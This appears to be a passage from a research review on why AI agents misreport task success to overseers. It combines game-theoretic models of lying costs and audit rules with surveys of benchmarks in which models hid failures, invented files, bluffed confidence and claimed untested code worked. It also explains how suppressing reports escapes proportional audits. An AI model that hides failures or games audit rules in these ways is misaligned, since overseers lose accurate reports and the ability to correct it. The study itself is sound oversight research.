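If the cost of lying is fixed, a slight exaggeration is as costly to the sender as a complete fabrication. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender for whom larger lies are increasingly costly. Kartik suggests these costs could come from penalties after random audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or an aversion to lying. In the model, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects it.

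Applied to an AI that reports how much of a task it has completed, one version of the model works as follows. All levels of completion are equally likely, and the AI would like the overseer's estimate to be too high by *b*. Its lying cost is *m* times the square of the exaggeration. Unless the work is nearly finished, an AI that has completed a share *x* of it claims a share *y*, where

*y* − *x* = (*b*/*m*)(1 − e^(−*my*/*b*)).

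With *b* = 0.1 and *m* = 1, an AI that has done 40% of the work claims about 50%, and one that has done 60% claims about 70%. The overseer knows this and subtracts the difference. The AI gains nothing from the exaggeration but can't safely stop, because the overseer would take a truthful claim of 60% to mean about 50%.

Discounting fails near the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate. With these values, every AI that has done more than about 86% of the work claims to have finished, so the overseer can infer only that the true figure is between 86% and 100%. Kartik proved that some such group always exists in his main model. As the penalty for lying grows, the group shrinks and reports approach the truth.

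This pattern differs from both the stable mix, in which outright lies are occasional, and the earlier auditing model, in which the lowest types lie the most. If an AI's reports follow Kartik's pattern, an overseer can learn how much to subtract from most of them, but a user who takes them at face value will be too optimistic nearly every time.

Training can only discourage an AI from departing from some standard, and that standard may be wrong. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models senders whose costs depend on how far a report departs from a private reference point, such as an internal checklist, rather than from the truth. Stricter compliance can then pass on the errors in that reference point. Similarly, a coding agent trained to match its reports to its test log would repeat any errors in the log.

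### How evidence could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when the overseer's behaviour or knowledge changes.

| Observation | AI weighs the risk of detection | AI learned to guess or please | AI bears a rising lying cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI learns that audits are more frequent | Misreports fall sharply past a threshold | No change without new training | Exaggeration shrinks if audits carry penalties |
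| The overseer already knows the truth | Misreports stop | Misreports continue | Exaggeration stops |
| Where false claims occur | Where acceptance is worth most relative to the risk | Where the AI is unsure, or where good news used to score well | At almost every level of success |
| Size of false claims | Few but large | Varied | Many but small |

If a model responds to audits, that alone would not show that its misreports are strategic. A model whose training included audits might have learned to write more carefully whenever a prompt mentions one. An experimenter could test for this by conveying the same chance of detection in an unfamiliar way, for example by mentioning in passing that the overseer has the test log open.

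## Whether models misreport more when checks are rare or stakes are high

If an AI weighs the risk of detection, changing that risk should change how often it misreports. The reporting game predicts more misreports when checks are rare or the AI's gain is large, but only if the audit rate is fixed in advance. The experiments on language models test only this case, because the researchers decide how checks will work before the model reports.

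In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reported an early version of this test in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. They had a language model act as a stock trader and varied its perceived risk of being caught for insider trading. Researchers have since tested newer models and stated the payoffs in numbers.

### Checks that follow the report

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reports that models make about their own decisions. A model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. One question describes two job candidates, and its parts include their race and gender, their punctuality and their experience. To check a rating, the researchers replace that part three times, for example by changing a White man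 to an Asian woman, and measure how often the answer changes. The model's penalty is the square of the difference between its rating and that frequency.

Each check requires extra queries, so a verifier can check only some of the ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them with the same budget:

- Under the proportional rule, a higher rating makes a check more likely, and a part rated 0 is almost never checked.
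- Under the report-independent rule, every part has the same fixed chance of a check, whatever the model says about it.

The proportional rule rewards underreporting because it concentrates checks on the parts with the highest ratings, which supposedly matter most. Suppose that two parts of a question each change the answer half of the time, and the verifier can check one of them. Three replacements cannot measure a frequency of one half exactly, so even a truthful rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 on average when checked. A rating of 0 would lose about 0.33. But a model that rates both parts 0 avoids all checks under the proportional rule and loses nothing. Under the report-independent rule, it would lose about 0.33 on average, compared with 0.08 for a truthful report.

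Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always gives the report with the best expected score. Under the proportional rule, it rated 63.1% of all parts truthfully and falsely rated the other 36.9% as 0. The truthful ratings include zeros for parts that had no influence. Such zeros probably made up nearly all of the truthful ratings, because when a bonus rewarded the agent for claiming influence, it also exaggerated 63.1% of all parts, and the exaggeration affected parts with no real influence. If so, the agent under the proportional rule falsely rated nearly every part that did have influence as 0. Under the report-independent rule, all of its ratings were truthful.

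The researchers then gave five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families a menu of possible reports. One was truthful, one suppressed everything by rating every part 0, one exaggerated everything, and the rest fell in between. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always switched with the rule, choosing suppression under the proportional rule and the truth under the report-independent one. In another version, the prompt described the checking rule but left the models to work out which report would earn most. They chose the truthful report much less often in this version, and their choices changed much less with the rule.

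The near-perfect switch is weak evidence about how a model would behave at work. The models were prompted to maximise their reward and pick the option with the highest figure, so they only had to compare numbers. Under the proportional rule, the instruction to maximise reward amounted to an instruction to lie, although the prompt didn't include one explicitly.

The weaker response is more informative because an AI at work might know how its overseer checks reports, but it wouldn't have a list of payoffs. The prompt stated that parts rated 0 would almost never be checked, which should have made the advantage of suppression easy to see. These models could follow an incentive once someone had calculated it for them, but they did not reliably calculate it themselves.

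Feedback on past reports may partly make up for the limits of the models' reasoning about the rule. In a further test, the models saw their running score over several rounds and suppressed more under the proportional rule. When the two strongest models played 20 rounds, the gap between the rules appeared early and remained stable. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, not as proof that the models had reached an equilibrium.

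Some false ratings appeared without any incentive. In one question, Helen had failed the maths part of an interview and John had done well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say who was good at maths. It answered John and gave gender a rating of 0, but its answer changed when the candidates' genders were changed. The prompt had only asked it to explain its decision. The rating may have been an honest mistake if the model couldn't identify what its answer depended on.

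This study varied what was checked, not how many checks there were, so it doesn't directly show that rare checks lead to more misreports. It does show how an overseer could accidentally discourage honesty. If the overseer mostly checks reports that mention a problem, an agent has a reason not to mention any, especially if checks sometimes penalise accurate reports.

The remedy is to choose some checks regardless of what the model reports. In the two-part example, more than 25% of checks would have to be chosen this way before telling the truth became better than complete suppression. Most of the real questions were easier, and 10% was enough to make about 98% of the simulated agent's ratings truthful.

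### Larger penalties and smaller audits

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, varied the penalty for misreporting more directly. GPT-4.1 played both a trader, who proposes financial positions, and a risk manager, who approves or rejects them. The trader attaches a few claims that the risk manager can check, such as whether the position is within the risk limit and whether it is meant to hedge or to speculate. In the penalty test, the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, regardless of what the trader had done before.

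If an audit always exposes a hidden violation, the reporting game's formula gives the audit rate that should deter a trader from hiding one. The table compares this threshold with what happened.

| Gain from approval | Loss if caught | Audit rate needed | Failed audits | Approved proposals that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

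Bad approvals were extremely rare with all three sets of payoffs, even where a 30% audit rate was less than half of what the formula requires. A trader that weighed the risk as the reporting game assumes would instead have hidden violations with the first two sets and admitted them with the third.

Failed audits are a poor measure of misreporting. An audit fails if any claim it covers breaks a limit or is inconsistent, so a trader who truthfully reported excessive risk could also fail. The small fall in failed audits from 20% to 17% under the heaviest penalty might reflect more honesty, safer proposals or both.

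Bańka and Chudziak also varied how many of the four claims each audit covered. The share of approved proposals that broke limits was 0.6% when audits covered one claim, 1.2% when they covered two and 1.0% when they covered all four. They conclude that the threat of a random spot check is enough to keep the whole report honest. In the reporting game, a check of one claim has less detection power than a check of four, so the model should have misreported more when audits covered only one.

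Besides deterrence, another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 had little tendency to hide violations in the first place. With the ordinary payoffs and no audits, bad approvals stayed below 1%. Bańka and Chudziak state that the trader exploited the absence of audits when the temptation was high, but the incentive test they describe used an audit rate of 30% throughout. The differences are also small compared with chance variation. With full audits, the rate of bad approvals was 0.2% in the penalty test and 1.0% in the other test, though the conditions appear to have been the same.

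### What the AI gains from a lie

In an experiment, high stakes can mean a large gain for the AI, a large possible loss for the overseer, or urgent language in the prompt. The reporting game covers urgent language only if it changes a payoff.

The clearest evidence about the AI's gain comes from *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025). Taylor and Bergen had eight models play simple two-player games. The model secretly chose option A or B, then sent the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it indicated one option when the model had chosen the other. They didn't mention deception in the prompt, but they told the model twice to earn as many points for itself as possible.

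The main game was matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can gain by misleading the other. In one comparison, every outcome was worth zero points. In another, the other player had already chosen when the model sent its message, so a lie could achieve nothing. In a third, the prompt reminded the model that lying is morally wrong. For the five models that lied most, the table shows the share of 144 games in which each model lied.

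| Model | A lie could pay | No points at stake | Message too late to matter | Told that lying is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 22% | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

All five models lied significantly less when they had nothing to gain from it. The other three, which were smaller or older, lied in 5% of the competitive games or fewer. The drop among the five supports the prediction that misreports increase with what the AI can gain, at least when nobody checks and lying carries no penalty. But Llama 3 70B still lied in about a fifth of the games where it had nothing to gain, so a substantial part of its lying did not depend on the payoff.

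The result is less clear when both players can gain. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, only Claude 3 Opus lied significantly less than in matching pennies. In 164 of the 172 lies in Stag Hunt, the model promised the cooperative option and then chose the safe one. Random mismatches between messages and choices would not produce this pattern.

Results from a version with three successive games also fit a strategic explanation poorly. Six models that had lied in the first game lied significantly less in the third, and GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying altogether. Taylor and Bergen had expected more lies in the last game, because lost trust could no longer affect a later game. Sobel's model of credibility makes a similar prediction about an enemy who waits to exploit trust.

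Wording mattered as much as payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Calling the options "cooperate" and "defect" instead of A and B raised Claude 3 Opus's rate of lying from 30% to 71% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 27% to 63%, though the points at stake were identical. A model may therefore lie more because a situation resembles stories about betrayal, so an experimenter who raises the stakes by rewriting a scenario can't assume that the change in payoff caused the change in behaviour.

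### Rewards and pressure in software work

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in a setting closer to ordinary work. It gave seven models software tasks that nobody could complete as specified. In one, a user with three days, 20 test accounts and 50 test records wanted proof that a program had no defects. The models had to write out their reasoning as well as an answer. An automated judge recorded active deception if the reasoning identified the demand as impossible but the answer presented it as achievable. Such an answer is a misreport in the strict sense because it contradicts the model's own reasoning.

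Each task had three versions. The neutral version only made the request. The reward version added a benefit for satisfying the user, such as a high rating or adoption of the model's proposal. The pressure version warned of the consequences of failure or insisted that the work be completed. The versions did not differ in the chance that someone would check the answer.

| Model | Neutral | Reward | Pressure |
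|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 45.8% | 60.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.8% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| All models | 49.88% | 55.60% | 68.45% |

The overall increases are statistically significant, but the models did not all respond in the same way. GPT-5.5 hardly responded to a reward but changed dramatically under pressure. Claude Opus 4.8 remained honest in nearly every case. GLM-5.2 misreported less when offered a reward, which Liu and colleagues suggest might result from training against such offers. GLM-5.2's result contradicts a general rule that a larger gain leads to more misreports.

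In the reporting game, the reward version's promise raises the AI's payoff from an accepted misreport, and the pressure version's threat lowers its payoff from admitting failure. With the earlier values and a 30% audit rate, hiding a failure is worth −0.5, so the AI admits it. If a threat lowers the payoff from admitting failure to −1, the AI does better by hiding it, and the overseer would have to check more than 40% of favourable reports to deter it. Punishing bad news can therefore cause misreports even when the reward for success stays the same.

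However, this account does not explain the neutral results. If nobody checks and there is no lying cost, an AI should hide every failure when it gains anything by doing so, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 seldom did. A lying cost instilled by training could explain their restraint, and GPT-5.5's jump would then mean that the pressure outweighed that cost.

A simpler possibility is that models read a forceful prompt as an instruction to produce what the user wants. When the neutral prompt required a program free of defects, GPT-5.5 explained that the tests could not prove there were none. Under pressure, it redefined the goal as having no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests and said the program met it. Its answer looked like the guarantee the user had requested, and it did not clearly tell the user that it had changed the standard.

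When Liu and colleagues reminded four of the models to be honest and allowed them to refuse unreasonable requests, active deception fell from 63.13% to 17.71%. That is a much larger change than either rewards or pressure produced across the seven models, even though the instructions added no checks and changed no payoffs. They might have restored an aversion to lying that the task had overridden, or simply indicated that the user would accept bad news.

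The benchmark also measures passive deception, in which a user openly asks for help misleading someone else. In one task, the model has to write a report saying that a failed software deployment succeeded. The rate of passive deception barely changed, from 64.29% in the neutral version to 62.62% with a reward and 65.24% under pressure. Here the user knows the truth, so the model is not misreporting to its own overseer. The request already makes the user's wishes clear, which may be why adding a reward or pressure has so little effect.

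Differences between kinds of work are only weak evidence that models misreport more where claims are harder to check. Active deception was most common in system design (64.76%), where there may be no working program to test, and least common in writing code (43.10%), where a user can run the result. But the rate was 61.19% in software testing, where a user could repeat many of the tests. The tasks also differ in many other ways that could affect these rates.

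The judge, Kimi-K2.6, agreed with people on 46 of 50 sample answers about active deception. That is accurate enough to establish GPT-5.5's jump to 55%, but not to distinguish 3.3% from 1.7%, which is four answers versus two in this benchmark.

### Pressure during a longer project

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a project in which one model completes 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up and a second model supervises it. The supervisor reviews every attempt, gives feedback and tracks how much it trusts the first model. Unexpected events interrupt about half of the tasks. Afterwards, a third model reads the full record and marks each deceptive report.

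In one run, a board demanded proof that a product was ready for large companies. Qwen3-235B responded with a plan that attributed 33% of lost customers to one technical gap and cited a file of user feedback that did not contain that figure.

Xu and colleagues wrote each event at four levels of pressure and compared the levels in two models. Figures after ± are standard errors.

| Pressure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3.1 |
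|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% ± 15 | 21% ± 6 |
| Medium | 58% ± 8 | 36% ± 11 |
| High | 65% ± 11 | 38% ± 7 |
| Critical | 51% ± 14 | 48% ± 8 |

DeepSeek V3.1's rate more than doubled between low and critical pressure, and the difference is nearly three times its standard error if the runs are independent. The evidence for GPT-4o is much weaker. Its rise from low to high pressure is about the size of its standard error, and so is its fall at the critical level. Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to write explicit statements about honesty and reliability under critical pressure. That could explain a real fall, but the figures are too uncertain to show that the rate fell.

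The pressure levels in this simulation combine larger consequences, greater urgency and closer scrutiny, so they don't isolate the effect of stakes. A larger gain for the AI should encourage misreports at a fixed audit rate, while closer scrutiny should discourage them, so their combined effect can't confirm or refute either prediction.

The events also do not separate the AI's stakes from the overseer's. In the mildest version of one event, two teams disagree about how boldly to advertise a product. In the critical version, the company could lose a $2 million pilot project and fall into a revenue crisis. The company would bear these losses, not the model. In the reporting game, larger losses of this kind do not change how often the AI misreports if the audit rate is fixed. In a stable mix, they make misreports rarer because the overseer tolerates a smaller share of false reports. The simulated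 supervisor reviewed every attempt whatever the stakes, so only the prediction for a fixed audit rate applies. DeepSeek V3.1's rise fits the game only if the model treats a larger loss for the company as a larger reward for pleasing its supervisor.

The way deception was scored may also explain some of the increase. Xu and colleagues assume that an event creates a motive to deceive, so they treat a false statement connected with it as strategic rather than as an error. They also instruct the model that marks the reports that a vague postponement may count as concealment in high-pressure events. The same evasive answer could therefore count as deceptive in an urgent version of an event but not in a mild one. People who marked ten complete projects mostly agreed with the model's judgements, but both may be more likely to label an answer deceptive when the motive is obvious.

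One case also casts doubt on how much detection matters by itself. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to say which round a document came from whenever it cited an earlier one. Two tasks later, Gemini claimed to have "internalized the requirements" for tracing its sources, but made the same mistake again. It repeated the mistake three tasks after that, despite another correction. The supervisor had detected the problem each time, so weak checks can't explain it. A penalty might have had more effect, but the model may also have been unable to apply the correction reliably.

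### How far the results apply to a mostly reliable AI

The experiments differ in what they asked the models to do and in how often the models misreported.

| Experiment | Checks | What the model was asked to do | Rate of misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed budget and a rule set in advance | Maximise its reward | Almost all or almost none when payoffs were listed |
| Bańka and Chudziak | 30% of proposals in the penalty test | Trade for the highest payoff | Not measured directly, but 0–1.2% of approved proposals broke a limit |
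| Taylor and Bergen | None | Maximise its own points | 0–49% of competitive games |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Meet an impossible demand | 2.5–90.8% of neutral tasks |
| Xu and colleagues | Review of every attempt | Satisfy a supervisor despite events designed to tempt it | 21–79% of reports across 11 models |

None of these experiments includes an overseer who checks less after a run of good reports and more after a bad one, so they can't test the stable mix's distinctive prediction that a larger gain or penalty for the AI changes how often the overseer checks instead of how often the AI misreports. They also don't show what happens when only the overseer's potential loss increases.

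Most of the rates are too high to describe a mostly reliable AI, but the active deception rates are less alarming than they look. Every task behind them was impossible, so they measure the share of failures that a model hides. Suppose 90% of an AI's work is sound. If it hides 2.5% of its failures, as GPT-5.5 did in the neutral version, about 0.3% of its favourable reports are false. If it hides 55%, as GPT-5.5 did under pressure, about 5.8% are false. More than nine in ten of its favourable reports would still be true, although the overseer in the reporting game would start checking once 2% were false.

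Models may also recognise a test, as Gemini 2.5 Pro often did when Smith and colleagues questioned it, and behave differently. Suppose an AI knows that its overseer normally checks 5% of favourable reports, well below the 20% needed to deter it. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is in a test where someone reads everything, it expects an audit rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. It would then admit its failures in the experiment even though it would hide them at work. Experiments can also overstate misreporting, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game may lie in it without being inclined to lie about real work.

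Testing a mostly reliable AI would also take much larger samples. An experimenter would need about 2,300 reports in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false reports from 1% to 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. Liu and colleagues collected 120 answers on impossible tasks from each model in each condition, so GPT-5.5's neutral rate of 2.5% amounts to three answers.

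## Whether models misreport most when their work has failed

If misreports are strategic, an AI should misreport most when it has something to hide, as bluffing is most common among animals too weak to fight. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti test a version of this prediction in which the AI hasn't failed yet but knows it probably will. Other researchers give agents tasks they cannot complete and examine what the agents tell the user afterwards.

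### A game about confidence

In the game, an AI agent learns how likely it is to succeed at a task and reports high or low confidence to the user. The user can delegate the task for a fee or do it herself, which takes more effort but always works. She learns how well the agent performs only if she delegates. The game has two rounds, and the agent collects its fee even if it fails, so its only reason not to overstate its confidence is that the user may not hire it again.

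The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever benefits it most. In the experiment, more able agents receive easy tasks 80% of the time and less able ones 20% of the time. All agents succeed at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.

A completed task is worth 1 to the user, the fee is 0.10 and her own effort costs her 0.50. On average she gets 0.75 by delegating an easy task, 0.05 by delegating a hard one and 0.50 by doing the work herself. She should therefore delegate only if she thinks the chance of success is above 60%.

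### Why honest reporting unravels

Suppose the user believed that every agent reported truthfully. She would then take a report of high confidence as proof that the task was easy. If the agent failed anyway, she would blame bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes fail. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence and collect the fee without losing her trust.

The agent would even gain reputation from a high report. An observer who thought the agent was as likely to be able as not would raise that probability to 80% after a high report and lower it to 20% after a low one. A later failure would change neither figure. Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is not an equilibrium in either round if the report affects what the agent earns.

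How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much one failure lowers the user's trust. Suppose the user thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of being able. If every strategic agent always claimed high confidence, the chance of success after such a claim would still be 62%, so she would delegate. But a failure would cut her belief in the agent's honesty from 50% to 13%, and she wouldn't delegate again.

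An agent with a hard task can then bluff, which earns the fee now and a 15% chance of the next one, or tell the truth, which earns nothing now but marks the agent as honest and secures the next fee. Bluffing is better for the agent if the present round carries more than about 46% of the weight in its total payoff.

A more patient agent can't always be honest, because the user would then go back to excusing failures. In this example it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. Exactly how patient it is affects only how readily the user hires it again, much as the AI's payoffs in the stable mix affect only the overseer's behaviour. If the user trusts the agent enough to hire it again even after a failure, bluffing carries no risk and a strategic agent always bluffs.

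An agent can also misreport in the other direction, by claiming low confidence about an easy task. This benefits the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make a high report a better sign because they always report high confidence about easy tasks, so the misreport can work only if the user thinks most agents are strategic.

For example, if the user thinks that 30% of agents are honest and 70% are able, there is an equilibrium in which strategic agents claim low confidence about every easy task and high confidence about 58% of hard ones. In response, she delegates after low reports and refuses after high ones. Agents and users seem unlikely to arrive at such a convention in practice.

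### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's position for the first round. They gave the model its true chance of success in the prompt, so it couldn't misreport through ignorance. They also told it that it was strategic and able, and asked it to maximise its total payoff. No real user took part. The researchers combined 25 sets of user beliefs with four weights on the present round, and presented an easy task and a hard task 20 times each for every combination, which produced 3,999 valid reports.

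The model misreported 56% of hard tasks, by claiming high confidence, and 1.7% of easy ones, by not claiming it. It could have misreported either kind, so this result is not true by definition.

The table shows how often the model bluffed on hard tasks, with the equilibrium rate in brackets.

| User's trust | Present round weighted 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High enough to survive a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
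| High enough to delegate once, but lost after a failure | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |
| Too low to delegate | 38% (none) | 50% (none) | 46% (none) | 53% (none) |

Where the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed less often. The close match in the second row is misleading, because the predicted 57% is an average of equilibrium rates that range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs. The model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%, so it hardly adjusted to its reputation. It bluffed more when the present round mattered most, but it did so even where a failure could not have hurt it.

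The model's pessimism about the user seems to explain much of this restraint. When she was certain to accept a high report, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, its estimate was less than half of that fee. Its choices were consistent with its estimates. When they favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues instructed the model to act as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true, so the 56% figure is weak evidence of how often it would bluff without such instructions. The bluffing rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across the five versions for which they report rates. Their main results come from the version with the lowest rate.

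They also tried real multiple-choice mathematics questions. The model answered each question once normally and once inside the game, and each time estimated its chance of being right. Across 1,088 pairs of answers, its average confidence rose from 82.2% to 85.8% in the game while its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.5%. Its confidence was 28.5 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

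When the model's confidence outside the game was below 60%, it claimed at least 60% inside the game in 65% of cases. Some of that rise may be chance, because a model can state different confidence each time it sees a question, and unusually low first answers tend to be followed by higher ones.

### What a wary user can recover

A user who believed all of the model's reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. She gains 0.25 each time she delegates an easy task rather than doing it herself, but loses 0.45 each time she accepts a bluff.

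A wary user who knew how often the agent bluffed, and who was right about the mix of agents she faced, could recover 29% of that loss. She would still lose about 48% of the potential gains. She could not recover the other 71% of the loss because she could no longer use the reports to tell hard tasks from easy ones well enough. If she thought there was a 90% chance that the agent was honest, she could recover only 5% of the loss.

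These estimates depend on assumptions about behaviour that the experiment did not measure. Arghal and colleagues assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, and that less able agents bluff as often as able ones in the first. In 20 of the cases, they told the model that it was less able, and it bluffed about 11 percentage points less often, so the 68% may be somewhat too high. But the version of the prompt that produced the most misleading reports raised the loss to 85%.

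### Agents with broken tools

The most direct evidence about failed work comes from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested. In some tasks, an agent had to answer a question from a file, but its file-reading tool was broken. In others, it had to download and analyse a document that did not exist. The instructions did not encourage lying or threaten the agent. GPT-5 judged whether the final answer disclosed the problem or the true source of the information.

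| What went wrong | Average share of tasks with no disclosure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The download tool was missing | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The document did not exist online | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

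For the tasks with a similar file nearby, the figures count only answers that matched that file's content without mentioning the substitution. When the requested document did not exist, agents invented a file and passed it off as genuine in 45% of cases. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem in these tasks, but it did not disclose the problem in 72.5% of the tasks where the download tool was missing.

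Some of the concealment occurred because many instructions required a strict format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to admit failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the concealment rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in one version of DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% in Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5.

A pilot study in *Truthgate* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a setting where failure was easy to admit. The model had to repair a program whose tests contradicted each other, then submit "done" or "not done" with a report. It hid no failures in 36 attempts, which suggests a true rate of hidden failures below about 8% in this setting. In one version, it edited the contradictory test and then submitted "done" in 9 of 12 attempts. A researcher who looked only at these actions would have counted nine lies, but the model disclosed the edit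 every time.

Neither strict formats nor random error can explain every false report. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents. Nine of the coding agents' final reports didn't match the records, and in all nine the agent claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion was false. If the errors were random, some agents should also have reported failures that hadn't happened, although nine false reports are a small sample.

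### What the developers measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes tests the company ran before releasing the model, compares Astra, its flagship, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests of honesty. One uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as that work has been checked when it hasn't. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

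The other test gives the model a task that normally requires a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention that it couldn't search ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses to discourage such deception in its own products. The ratios show improvement but not how common misreports still are, since a fourfold reduction could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

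Anthropic reportedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 pre-written records of coding sessions and asked it to summarise the work. The records contained failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that hadn't passed. The model left the failures out 3.7% of the time. Because someone else had written the records, the test doesn't measure whether the model would notice and report its own failures.

### Two rates that can move in opposite directions

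A misreporting rate can be measured as a share of failures or as a share of all reports. Two hypothetical models illustrate how this difference matters more as models improve.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is sound | 80% | 98% |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 200 | 20 |
| Share of failures hidden | 10% | 50% |
| Failures hidden per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 10 |
| False share of favourable reports | 2.4% | 1.0% |

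The newer model gives users half as many false reports, even though it is five times as likely to hide a given failure. Users can judge how far to trust a favourable report from the share of reports that are false, but the share of failures hidden is a better guide to how the model behaves when its work has failed.

OpenAI's coding test does not show whether Astra misrepresents its work less because it admits more of its failures or because it fails less often. The search test is more informative because the tool is always unavailable, so a tenfold drop in misrepresentation means that Astra discloses this limitation more often.

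That drop goes against the stable mix's prediction that better systems hide a larger share of their failures. But the prediction depends on an overseer checking a more reliable AI less often, and the search test had no such overseer. Training may also have made the newer model more honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's specific measures against deception explain why GPT-5 did so well in some of their tasks.

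*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also reports a rate per failure, for agents that carry out tasks in simulated personal apps, where a database shows whether they succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, which fits the stable mix's prediction if those rates are also per failure. But the paper gives a simpler explanation, which is that the agents claimed to have finished easy tasks after barely exploring them.

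### Whether the models knew they had failed

An agent that barely checks may not know it has failed, so its false claim could come from ignorance rather than an attempt to hide the failure. Guo and colleagues raise a related possibility about their own results: an error from a broken tool may appear as one short line among many, and a model may treat it as a minor glitch and carry on.

The mathematics questions show how large the effect of ignorance can be compared with that of incentives. The model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. Of the 9.6-point increase, 6.1 points came from lower accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues could not explain, and only 3.5 came from higher stated confidence. These averages understate the game's effect on reports, because the model also became worse at signalling which answers were wrong.

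Ignorance poorly explains many of the broken-tool cases. In some of the ten sessions that Guo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent's own code printed a message such as "Dose found: None" before the agent gave the user a specific dose. An agent that writes a file itself also has clear evidence that it didn't download the file. The ten sessions are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often agents had such evidence.

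Instructions provide broader evidence. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problems, concealment in the tasks with a broken reading tool or an unhelpful file fell sharply:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 77.5% | 30.0% |

The instruction didn't indicate that anything had gone wrong. It may have made the models look more carefully, but the size of the change suggests they could often have reported the problem without it. The change doesn't show that the models had strategically left the problem out before, because a model that learned to produce answers that look complete would also respond to such an instruction.

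Many false claims fall between knowing concealment and honest error. Four of the nine false reports in *AgentSWE* said that code worked or that the agent had verified it, although the agent had never run the final version. Such an agent may not know whether the code works, but it has the information to know that it hasn't tested it. Newer models can do the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples of the model falling short of a human researcher. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, most of them involve fabricating, ignoring instructions or corrections, or skipping an easy check.

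Training could encourage an agent to avoid finding out whether its work has failed. If evaluators penalise the agent for claiming success after a failed test but not for skipping the test, it does better by skipping it. To discourage this, an overseer would have to ask what the agent checked as well as whether the work succeeded, and compare the answers with the record of what it did.

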